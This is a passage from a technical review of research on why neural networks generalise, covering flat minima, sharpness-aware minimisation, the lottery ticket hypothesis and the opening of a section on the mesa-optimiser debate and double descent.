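In the example, the adaptive measure is $b^2a^2 + a^2b^2 = 2$ at both (1, 1) and (0.1, 10). Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues showed in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) that this invariance also covers the rescalings available in modern architectures such as transformers. It does not cover every change of coordinates, since in the cubed example the measure is 64 for $w$ and 576 for $s$.

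The rescaling objection applies less to description length than to curvature. Compared with (1, 1), the weights (0.1, 10) need ten times more precision in $a$ and ten times less in $b$, so over a fixed range they take about the same number of bits. The two effects do not cancel in a network whose layers have different numbers of weights, but a sender could always transmit the rescaled copy that takes the fewest bits.

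### Correlation studies

In 2017, *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* concluded that some combination of sharpness and weight size seemed to capture much of how networks generalise. Once the mathematical question was partly answered, researchers turned to large collections of trained networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and compared more than 40 candidate measures.

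Studies of this kind usually report Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the sharper one has the higher test error and −1 if it has the lower, and the correlation is the average score. A correlation of 1 means that sharpness ranks the networks perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 from the 2019 study for two measures that combine sharpness with weight norms, which means that they put about 68 and 70 per cent of pairs in the right order. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the 2019 study as finding a strong correlation for sharpness, so the version of the measure evidently matters. They also cite criticism that the study's method could hide cases in which a measure fails.

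For their own study, they separated a strong hypothesis from a weak one. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness and test error are highly correlated. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks of the same architecture trained on the same data, which should make the task easier for sharpness. These are the results for adaptive sharpness, with the worst movement of the weights rather than the average:

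| Networks | Number | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Not predictive on ImageNet; negative on altered images |
| BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0.30 and −0.36 in two versions of the measure |
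| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | No strong positive correlation; −0.68 in one version |

A negative correlation means that flatter networks did worse. The test errors of the 56 ImageNet transformers ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, so too little variation does not explain the lack of a relation. Unfinished training does not explain it either, at least on CIFAR-10, where the comparison included only networks with at most 1 per cent training error. The tests covered 12 definitions of sharpness and supported neither hypothesis.

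The ResNet results may explain the older positive results. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation (altered copies of the images) and the same mixing of training examples, sharper networks had higher test error. This relation did not hold across networks trained with different settings.

Within these groups, sharpness mostly tracked the step size, with larger steps leading to flatter solutions. For ResNets trained from scratch, larger steps can also improve generalisation, so flatness and accuracy go together. When fine-tuning CLIP, larger steps hurt generalisation because they overwrite some of what the model learned from a much larger data set. The models fine-tuned with larger steps were flatter but made more errors on sketches and other unusual versions of the ImageNet categories. Flatness therefore seems to predict good generalisation when the step size that produces it also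 helps the model generalise.

A simple model suggests that no single definition of sharpness will work for every problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered a linear predictor in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. With a suitable scaling, the average version of adaptive sharpness is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$ and the worst-case version is the largest $|\beta_i|$. Both versions equal 3 for a solution with coefficients (3, 0, 0). For one with coefficients (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the average version is 4.5 and the worst-case version is 1.5. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average version, and the second is flatter by the worst-case version. The first kind of solution tends to generalise better when only a few inputs matter, and the second when many do. In 200 such models trained on a sparse problem, a measure of the average kind had a correlation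 of around 0.8 with test loss, but choosing it required knowing that the problem was sparse.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Correlations cannot tell a cause from a side effect of the step size. A better test is to push training towards flat solutions and see whether accuracy improves. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, is meant to do this. Instead of the loss at the current weights, it minimises the worst loss within a small radius $\rho$:

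$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} f(w+\delta)$$

Suppose two valleys both have zero training loss at the bottom, one with a curvature of 200 and the other with 0.02. The loss that ordinary training minimises is the same at both minima. But the worst loss within a radius of 0.05 is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 200 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$ in the first valley and 0.000025 in the second, so SAM favours the second.

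Finding the exact worst point would be slow, so each update approximates it. The algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes a second gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary step.

SAM often improves accuracy. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared ResNet-18 networks trained with and without SAM, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same order of training data. SAM raised average test accuracy from 72.0 to 79.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0 to 55.6 per cent on CIFAR-100. When training already included randomly cropped and rotated images, accuracy rose less, from 88.6 to 90.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 69.7 to 70.5 per cent on CIFAR-100.

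These gains would support a causal role for flatness if they came from reduced sharpness. But SAM changes the whole course of training, so they could have another cause.

### Equally flat solutions

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a case where sharpness-minimising algorithms must do more than minimise sharpness to generalise better. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the correct output is the product of the first two. For several small networks, they asked whether every solution with the lowest possible Hessian trace generalises, and whether the solution SAM finds does. Their experiments used 100 training examples of 30 numbers each, and SAM processed one example at a time.

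| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a hidden unit adds to its weighted inputs. The simplified form of layer normalisation used here rescales the hidden units' outputs to a fixed overall length.

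In a network without biases, the flattest solutions provably generalise once there are somewhat more examples than input dimensions, and SAM reached perfect test accuracy. The same was true of a network with simplified batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit across the training examples. In that network, SAM also found the relevant inputs, which were the first two. The first-layer weights attached to each of them had a norm of about 42, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

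A network with biases can memorise its training data without reaching a less flat minimum. A suitable bias keeps a hidden unit off unless the input is one particular training example. With 100 such units, one for each training example, the network gives the right answer on all 100 examples and outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs. Another solution uses four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers, and is right on every input.

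Both solutions have the same trace, the lowest possible. Wen and colleagues showed that the squared length of the output's gradient is at least $2\sqrt{d+1}$ for every example, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For $d = 30$ that is about 11.1. The loss here has no factor of one half, so the trace is twice the average of these squared lengths, or at least about 22.3. The network reaches this minimum when the two layers are suitably balanced on each example, whether many examples share a hidden unit or each has its own.

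In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse and began to fall after 4,000 epochs. Pushing towards flatness therefore made generalisation worse. With layer normalisation, SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly, even though equally flat memorising solutions also exist. Sharpness cannot explain why SAM found the solution that generalised, so some other property of the algorithm must have favoured it.

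The task is artificial. Vardhan and colleagues, whose 2026 theorem links the flattest solutions to generalisation, reply that the counterexample depends on its discrete inputs. The memorising construction requires every training example to be a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and they say Gaussian inputs are unlikely to meet this condition when there are as many examples as dimensions. This looks mistaken, because 100 random points in 100 dimensions are almost always all corners, just as three random points in a plane almost always form a triangle. The construction therefore seems to work for Gaussian inputs too, at least for networks with biases.

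Vardhan and colleagues also tested their theory on networks with 5,000 hidden units and 500 training examples. The flattest solutions generalised in most of the cases the theory covers, but not for ReLU networks when the correct output depended on a single direction of the input. However, they drew the first-layer weights at random and optimised only the output weights, so they did not test networks whose hidden units are tuned to individual examples, which can be flat and still generalise poorly.

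### Sharper networks that generalise better

In the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, the networks that generalised best were often the sharpest. They applied SAM, weight decay and image augmentation separately and in combination, and measured sharpness in three ways. One was the Fisher–Rao norm, which is based on the product of each weight with its gradient and does not change when layers are rescaled. These are the averages for ResNet-18:

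| Training | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 Fisher–Rao norm | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.032 | 53.0% | 0.294 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 55.6% | 0.399 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 52.1% | 0.861 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 54.3% | 1.788 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.940 | 69.7% | 3.587 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.571 | 70.5% | 4.179 |

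On both data sets the network without regularisation was the flattest, and the most accurate network was the sharpest by this measure. Even SAM alone increased sharpness. But weight decay alone made the networks sharper without making them more accurate, and on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427.

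Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a good solution to a hard problem may need to be sharp. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points, with a wider or narrower gap between the circles. All the networks classified every test point correctly, but those trained on narrower gaps ended at sharper minima. Training on random labels also produced sharp minima, in some cases orders of magnitude sharper. A sharp minimum can therefore be a sign of memorisation or of a correct but narrow boundary between classes.

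Some of these differences may also simply reflect how confident the networks are. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises low confidence in the correct answer. In a classifier with two classes, the curvature of this loss with respect to the output score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. The curvature is about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and about 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$, so the more confident network is about a hundred times flatter on that example, though both give the same answer. A network can keep getting more confident, and therefore flatter, long after it has fitted every training example.

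The unregularised CIFAR-10 networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy, so they could become extremely confident, while those trained with both augmentation and SAM reached about 98 per cent. The difference was far larger on TinyImageNet, where networks trained with augmentation classified only about 71 per cent of the training images correctly and had a Fisher–Rao norm of 25.9. Some of the extra sharpness under regularisation therefore probably comes from a looser fit to the training set. The same could be true of the circles, because every network trained for the same number of epochs and the closer circles were harder to fit. The results still count against using flatness as a general sign of good generalisation, but they are weaker evidence that sharpness itself is useful.

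### Language models

The evidence from language models is thinner. In the most direct test, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 50 BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the random seed used in training. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences designed to expose crude shortcuts, such as relying on shared words. On one set of these, error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, and sharpness barely predicted which models would fail.

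Sensitivity to changes in the weights may matter more when a network will be trained further. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pre-training can lower a language model's performance after instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions. Their controlled experiments suggest that the longer a model is pre-trained, the more its performance suffers when its weights are later changed, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. They derived the same effect in a linear model that learns its features one after another.

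This reason to care about flatness differs from the one Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave. Their claim was about new data with the weights fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights as well as the data. A model could be robust to one of these changes but not the other.

### Cause, correlate or by-product

On present evidence, low curvature is mostly a by-product of how a network was trained. Step size, confidence and the difficulty of the task all affect curvature, and each can also affect test error, sometimes lowering one while raising the other. This would explain why flatness predicts accuracy in some collections of networks and not in others. Keskar and colleagues compared networks that differed only in batch size, which is likely to show a clear relation between flatness and accuracy even if flatness itself has no effect on generalisation.

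Flatness may still directly cause generalisation in particular settings, such as the small networks without biases whose flattest solutions provably generalise. Dziugaite and Roy's bound also remains valid, because it depends on description length and not curvature alone. But it sets only an upper limit on test error, so it gives no reason to expect the flatter of two networks to be more accurate.

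## 2018 to 2026: Winning tickets and the claim that training selects them

The lottery-ticket account came out of pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network so that it needs less memory and computation. Pruning can remove over 90 per cent of a network's weights without lowering its accuracy. Training only the small network would take less computation, but researchers who tried this from new random weights mostly got worse results. Frankle and Carbin found that such networks do train well if each remaining weight starts from the value it had before the large network was trained.

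### Iterative magnitude pruning

Their method for finding these small networks is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the full network random starting weights $\theta_0$ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20 per cent of the remaining weights that are closest to zero. A mask $m$, with a 1 for every surviving weight and a 0 for every deleted one, records the result.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values. The network is now $m \odot \theta_0$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.
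5. Train this smaller network and go back to step 3, until few enough weights remain.

Each round keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude after training and resets them to their original values for the next round. A weight that starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.9 is kept and reset to 0.02, while one that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.01 is removed.

Each round keeps 80 per cent of the weights that were left, so the share remaining after $n$ rounds is $0.8^n$. That is 51 per cent after three rounds, about 11 per cent after ten and 3.5 per cent after fifteen. A network with 266,000 weights would have about 28,600 left after ten rounds. Every round needs a full training run, so finding very small tickets takes a lot of computation. Deleting all the unwanted weights in a single round takes less computation, but the smallest tickets it finds are larger.

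### Results in small networks

Frankle and Carbin tested the method on Lenet, a fully connected network for MNIST digits, and on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They measured learning speed by the number of training steps it took to reach the lowest validation loss, and recorded test accuracy at that step.

| Network | Weights | Largest gain in test accuracy | Fastest learning, relative to full network |
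|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 0.3 points, with 13.5% of weights left | 1.6 times, with 21% left |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left | 3.5 times, with 8.8% left |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left | 3.5 times, with 9.2% left |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left | 2.5 times, with 15.1% left |

Further pruning eventually undid the gains. Lenet returned to its original accuracy when 3.6 per cent of its weights remained, while the convolutional networks stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2 per cent remained.

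Frankle and Carbin tested whether the starting values mattered by keeping each mask but drawing new random weights. With 21 per cent of Lenet's weights left, the re-randomised networks took 2.5 times as long as the winning tickets to reach their lowest validation loss, and were half a percentage point less accurate. Their accuracy dropped below the full network's at that size, whereas the winning tickets' accuracy did not do so until only 2.9 per cent of the weights remained. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, however, moderately pruned networks kept or improved their accuracy with new weights, so the pattern of connections also seems to help.

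Frankle and Carbin found that the winning weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they had not simply started close to their final values.

The winning tickets also generalised slightly better than the full network. Nearly all versions of Lenet fitted the training set perfectly by the end of training, but the winning tickets scored up to 0.35 points higher on the test set. Frankle and Carbin suggested that large networks might contain simpler representations of the task. But the gap is weak evidence for a theory of generalisation, because the full Lenet generalised almost as well without pruning.

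### Larger networks and rewinding

The method failed on deeper networks with standard training settings. VGG-19 has 20 million weights, and the Resnet-18 tested had about 270,000. With the usual step size of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, pruned versions of both did no better from their original starting weights than from new ones. A step size of 0.01 produced winning tickets in Resnet-18, but the best of them reached only 89.5 per cent accuracy, one percentage point below the full network trained at 0.1. Raising the step size gradually over the first 10,000 steps worked better for VGG-19, producing winning tickets with as few as 1.5 per cent of its weights. Frankle and Carbin found no such schedule for Resnet-18 at its original step size.

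Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general fix, called rewinding, in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They reset the surviving weights to their values from early in the full network's training, rather than from the very start. Rewinding to step 100 of about 112,000 for VGG-19, and to step 500 of 30,000 for Resnet-18, was enough to make the subnetworks more accurate than the full networks. On ImageNet, a Resnet-50 with 70 per cent of its weights removed matched the full network when rewound to 4.4 per cent of the way through training.

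They also trained copies of the same subnetwork on the same data in different orders, and measured how far apart the final weights were. For Lenet, the average distance was 20.7 for winning tickets and 58.6 for random subnetworks of the same size. For Resnet-18 with standard settings, where the method found no winning tickets, the average was 66.4 for the subnetworks it produced and 66.7 for random ones. With rewinding, copies of Resnet-18's subnetworks ended much closer together, and their accuracy rose at about the same time. Frankle and colleagues suggested that sparse networks are especially sensitive to the noise of SGD in the first steps, and that a short period of dense training takes them past this stage. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which replaced their paper, reports that copies trained from a late enough point reach the same minimum, with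 low loss along the straight line between them.

Rewinding makes the lottery comparison less apt. If a subnetwork trains well only from step 500, its success depends partly on those 500 steps of training inside the full network, not just on a lucky random draw. Frankle and colleagues could remove 80 per cent of ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy by rewinding to epoch 6 of 90, by which point the full network had trained on all 1.28 million images six times.

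### Whether the starting weights matter

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned whether the original starting weights have any special value. They pruned networks for CIFAR-10 in one round, then trained the remainder from either the original starting weights or new random ones. These are the test accuracies with 80 per cent of the weights removed:

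| Network | Initial step size | Original starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1 | 93.74% | 93.72% |
| VGG-16 | 0.01 | 92.75% | 92.07% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 91.83% | 91.69% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 90.92% | 89.71% |

The original weights helped only at the smaller step size, which gave lower accuracy overall. When Liu and colleagues removed whole convolutional filters instead of single weights, the original weights gave no advantage at either step size.

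Frankle and Carbin replied that their own VGG-19 results agreed up to 80 per cent pruning, but that the starting weights became important beyond that. Their winning tickets with 1.5 per cent of the weights support this. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, VGG-16 pruned by 95 per cent reached 93.18 per cent accuracy from the original weights and 93.05 per cent from new ones, a difference within the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues pruned in a single round and did not raise the step size gradually, so both results can be right. Whether the starting weights matter seems to depend on extreme sparsity and on raising the step size gradually early in training.

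Liu and colleagues argued more broadly that pruning is useful because it finds a good architecture rather than good weights. For one version of ResNet-34 with filters removed, continuing to train the surviving trained weights gave 72.29 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, while training the same small network from scratch gave 72.91 per cent. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributes this result to a poor step-size schedule and reports that continued training does better with an improved one. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that continued training generally does better, especially on ImageNet. But these later results do not show that a winning ticket's starting values are special, because they concern trained weights and a winning ticket keeps only untrained ones.

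### Subnetworks that work without training

A stronger version of the hypothesis is that a large random network contains subnetworks that perform well without training. Ramanujan and colleagues proposed this in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, first released in 2019, and Malach and colleagues proved a version of it in 2020, as Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner recount in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (2026).

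Later proofs that need smaller random networks use sums of subsets. Suppose a good network needs a connection of strength 0.7, and a random network has ten parallel connections with strengths between −1 and 1. Each of the ten can be kept or deleted, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible totals for the strengths kept, and at least one of these will usually be within 0.01 of 0.7. Repeating this for every connection produces a close copy of the good network inside the random one.

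But the construction would work equally well for a strength of −0.3. If the random network is large enough, it also contains close copies of useless networks and of networks that have memorised random labels. The existence of a good subnetwork is therefore no reason to expect SGD to find it. SGD also adjusts all the weights together rather than searching by deletion. To find good untrained subnetworks in practice, researchers have to run a separate optimisation over the dense network.

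### The hypothesis and the conjecture

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, if a full network with initial weights $\theta_0$ reaches test accuracy $a$ after $j$ steps, then some mask $m$ keeps only a small share of the weights and lets the smaller network $m \odot \theta_0$, trained alone, reach at least $a$ in at most $j$ steps. Martinelli and colleagues regard this as thoroughly validated, citing experiments on many kinds of network. That is fair if the hypothesis includes the rewound version, since the original version failed on standard deep networks.

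According to the lottery ticket conjecture, SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork within the large network. Frankle and Carbin called this untested, and their pruning experiments could not have tested it, because they trained the subnetwork after removing it from the large network. A subnetwork's success on its own does not establish that it was the reason the large network succeeded.

Martinelli and colleagues collected more than 30 passages that use the lottery comparison to explain the success of large networks, sometimes as if it were an established result. The passages come from papers, lecture slides and blogs, including posts on LessWrong, a forum where people also used the conjecture in arguments about mesa-optimisers. Because the team searched specifically for such passages, the collection does not show how common the mistake is.

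Even the hypothesis has had limited practical use. In passages that Martinelli and colleagues quote, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) accept that winning tickets exist broadly but say that identifying them before training is impractical. They value the idea mainly for its influence on theories of sparsity, pruning and efficiency. Iterative pruning does not reduce the computation needed for training, since it may need fifteen full runs to find a network that could then be trained in one. Ordinary hardware is also poorly suited to the scattered connections that remain after pruning.

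### Adding units to a winning ticket

In a lottery, a winning ticket wins regardless of the other tickets. If the same were true of neural networks, a large network that contained a winning ticket would always train successfully. Martinelli and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate a fixed network with four hidden units, so that success clearly meant a perfect imitation. Networks that also had four hidden units could achieve this, but only 7 of 100 random starts did.

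They added a fifth hidden unit with random weights to each of these seven winning starts and trained the enlarged networks, using 30 random draws per start. Every enlarged network contained a winning ticket, but only about 65 per cent of the runs succeeded. A winning ticket therefore didn't guarantee success, though it probably helped.

The extra unit can interfere because all the units learn from the same error. Suppose the correct output is 5 and the ticket's units together produce 3. Gradient descent then pushes their output up. If the new unit adds 4, the total is 7, and gradient descent pushes the ticket's output down. Training succeeds only if the added weights also reach values that don't disrupt the result.

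A second experiment used winning tickets from Conv-6, the deepest of Frankle and Carbin's three small convolutional networks. Martinelli and colleagues restored some of the deleted connections, chose their weights so that the ticket's first gradient pointed as far as possible in the opposite direction, and then trained the networks as normal. The enlarged networks were less accurate than the tickets at nearly all levels of pruning, apart from the most extreme, where the added capacity seems to have made up for the interference.

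When they gave the restored connections ordinary random weights, the networks did as well as the tickets or slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues correctly reply that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a winning ticket always suffices. But the conjecture is meant to explain why ordinary random networks train well, and their starting weights aren't chosen to disrupt a subnetwork. The five-unit experiment is better evidence against the conjecture because its added weights were random, though the network was tiny. The Conv-6 results don't settle whether the remaining weights usually interfere with tickets in larger networks.

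### Counting the tickets

The conjecture also seems to imply that large networks should almost never fail, because the number of subnetworks grows so quickly with width. A hidden layer of $w$ units contains $\binom{w}{4}$ different sets of four. If each set fails independently with probability $p$, and one success is enough, the whole network fails with probability

$$p^{\binom{w}{4}}$$

If four units have a failure rate of 0.9, the predicted failure rate for a layer of eight is $0.9^{70}$, or about 0.06 per cent, because eight units contain 70 sets of four. At widths of five, six and seven, the predictions are 59, 21 and 2.5 per cent.

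Martinelli and colleagues measured the failure rate by training 4,000 networks at each width from four to seven on a similar imitation task. The rate fell as width increased, but far more slowly than this formula predicts.

The formula counts the same units many times. In a layer of five, any two sets of four have three units in common, so they can hardly be independent. Martinelli and colleagues tried two less extreme ways of counting. One allows only sets with no units in common. The other treats each unit as a separate chance to learn one of four required features, and the network succeeds if at least four units do so. With the same starting failure rate of 0.9, these give very different predictions for eight units:

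| What counts as an independent chance | Predicted failure rate with eight units |
|---|---|
| Every set of four units | 0.06% |
| Every single unit | 24% |
| Sets of four with no units in common | 81% |

The measured failure rates lay between the predictions of the last two methods. This rules out the popular argument that a huge number of subnetworks makes success almost certain. It is weaker evidence against the conjecture as Frankle and Carbin stated it, because they said only that a larger network has more potential tickets, not that the tickets succeed or fail independently.

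### From local minima to saddle points

Martinelli and colleagues propose an alternative explanation, in which extra units create new ways out of bad solutions. They rely on theorems that Fukumizu and Amari published in 2000 for networks with one hidden layer. A network is stuck at a local minimum when every small change to its weights raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. Splitting one of its hidden units into two copies with the same incoming weights, and dividing the original outgoing weight between them, doesn't change the function the network computes. But the larger network's weights typically lie at a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

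A small example shows how this happens. Suppose each hidden unit computes $(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2$, the correct output is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and the training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. A network with a single unit can get stuck at weights of about (1.29, 0), where it outputs $\tfrac{5}{3}x_1^2$ and has a loss of 0.83. Changing the second weight to either 0.1 or −0.1 raises the loss to 0.88.

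Now replace the unit with two copies, each with an outgoing weight of one half. Changing the second weight to 0.1 in both copies still raises the loss to 0.88. But changing it to 0.1 in one and −0.1 in the other lowers the loss to 0.82, because the terms in $x_1x_2$ cancel. If the copies continue to move apart and reach (1, 1) and (1, −1), the network computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2$$

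and the loss is zero. Martinelli and colleagues call the direction in which the copies separate an escape dimension.

They observed the same process in a network with three hidden units trained to imitate one with four. The smaller network got stuck at a small but non-zero loss. They went back to the same starting weights, split one unit into two nearly identical copies, and trained again. The loss levelled off near the old minimum, then the copies moved apart and the network reached a perfect solution. In a similar experiment, splitting one of four units lowered the loss but led to another imperfect minimum, so extra units do not guarantee a perfect solution.

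Other researchers have extended the theorems to deeper networks. This kind of splitting creates both regions of zero loss and saddles inherited from smaller networks. By count, the zero-loss regions outnumber the saddles once a layer has about one and a half times as many units as the task requires. Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that this count does not give the probability of reaching a zero-loss region, which depends on how much of weight space leads there. Some saddles are also so flat that training slows down or stops near them. Their account therefore explains how width can help but, like the conjecture, doesn't predict the measured failure rates.

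Martinelli and colleagues also address only trainability and explicitly leave generalisation aside. Extra units make random labels easier to fit as well as true ones, so explaining how networks escape bad minima cannot explain why the solutions they reach work on new data.

### Selection among units and features

Some researchers keep the idea that training selects but give a different account of what it selects. According to Martinelli and colleagues' summary, Pinson (2026) describes individual hidden units as competing to learn each feature in *It's Not a Lottery, It's a Race*. The first unit to learn the feature grows, and the loss falls.

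A simplified version shows why a small initial advantage can decide the outcome. Let two units learn the same feature, whose correct strength is 1. Unit $i$ has incoming and outgoing weights both equal to $s_i$, so it contributes $s_i^2$. With squared loss and very small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to

$$s_i\,(1 - s_1^2 - s_2^2)$$

The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both units, so the ratio between $s_1$ and $s_2$ never changes. If they start at 0.01 and 0.001, the first eventually contributes 99 per cent of the output and the second 1 per cent. The second unit could have learned the feature alone, but by the time it has grown noticeably, hardly any error is left to correct.

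This resembles the conjecture, since training favours the unit with the better start. But the outcome for each unit depends on the others, which is not how lottery tickets work. Pinson's analysis also assumes that the starting weights are close to zero and that the same examples activate a unit throughout the period studied. It may not apply to ordinary networks, where units often switch on for different examples during training.

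Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, looked for selection inside small trained networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden units. Their networks learned logical formulas that are true if all four variables in at least one group are true. This setting lets researchers read off how each hidden unit responds to each group. A unit that supports a true answer typically develops four positive connections to a group, which works roughly like a logical "and". A unit that supports a false answer develops one positive and three negative connections.

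At the start of training, some units are already close to one of these patterns. For example, three positive connections and one negative are one sign change away from four positive ones. Bebchuk and Shavit found that training completes some of these near-patterns but not others. It completes them less often in units that already carry several patterns, where another would interfere.

Their main example follows one network through pruning, with a mask that keeps the largest 25 per cent of the trained weights in the hidden layer:

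| Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 97.8% |
| Trained weights with the mask applied | 72.5% |
| Starting weights with the mask applied, no training | 85.6% |
| Starting weights with the mask applied, after training | 96.3% |

The masked starting weights did well without any training, which is a small instance of the stronger version of the hypothesis. After training, the sparse network was nearly as accurate as the full one, but often had its patterns in different units. In one case, a pattern moved out of a unit that would otherwise have had four. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of compatible starting points for the required patterns, rather than particular weights that must end up in particular places.

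This is the most direct evidence that dense training builds on promising features of the starting weights. It supports a looser form of the conjecture, in which training selects features that work together rather than selecting a separate subnetwork. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claim to small networks that compute logical formulas, and larger networks may not have patterns that anyone could identify in advance.

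### Predictions about the solutions

If SGD trains one sparse subnetwork and the other weights hardly matter, deleting those weights after training should barely reduce accuracy, even without retraining. In Bebchuk and Shavit's example, accuracy fell by 25 points, so the deleted weights mattered a good deal. The looser form of the conjecture predicts less. It implies that the features a network learns should be partly predictable from its starting weights, and that a network with different starting weights may place the same features in different units. Wider networks should also train more reliably, though not at the rate that a count of subnetworks suggests.

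Under the lottery ticket account, solutions should have few important weights. These weights may need exact values, unlike those at a flat minimum, so rounding them could be harmful.

Sparsity alone does not ensure that a network's description is too short to allow memorisation. Lenet pruned to 3.6 per cent of its 266,000 weights keeps about 9,600, which take about 306,000 bits to store at 32 bits each. Recording which weights survived takes roughly another 60,000 bits. The total of about 366,000 bits is only about 4 per cent of the original size, but it exceeds the roughly 199,000 bits needed to store the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images. The pruned network could therefore, in principle, have stored every label. An explanation of generalisation would also have to show that the surviving weights need far fewer than 32 bits each, or that training favours simple functions for some other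 reason.

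## 2019 to 2022: The dispute over mesa-optimisers

In December 2019, the idea that training favours simple functions became part of an argument about AI safety. Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, that larger networks find simpler solutions. If so, mesa-optimisers might become more likely as networks grow. The replies were partly about whether flat minima or lottery tickets better explained which solutions SGD tends to find.

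### Double descent

Hubinger's evidence was double descent, a pattern in how test error changes as models grow. Belkin and colleagues found that after test error falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts, it can fall again once the model is large enough to fit its training data exactly. Test error peaks around the smallest size that allows an exact fit, which is called the interpolation threshold.

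A linear model with two training examples can produce the whole curve. Suppose the correct weights for two inputs are (1, 1), but noise has shifted both training answers by 1. The inputs (−1, 3) have the answer 3 instead of 2, and the inputs (0, 1) have 0 instead of 1. A third input, with values 2 and 0 in the two examples, does not affect the correct answer. Where several sets of weights fit equally well, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. If new inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the learned weights and (1, 1, 0).

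| Inputs the model uses | Learned weights | Norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Second | (0, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| First and second | (−3, 0, 0) | 3 | 17 |
| All three | (−0.6, 0, 1.2) | 1.34 | 5 |

With two weights, exactly one solution fits both examples, including their noise. With three weights, the solutions form a line, and gradient descent converges to the shortest. Extra weights can never make the shortest solution longer, because setting them to zero gives back the old one.

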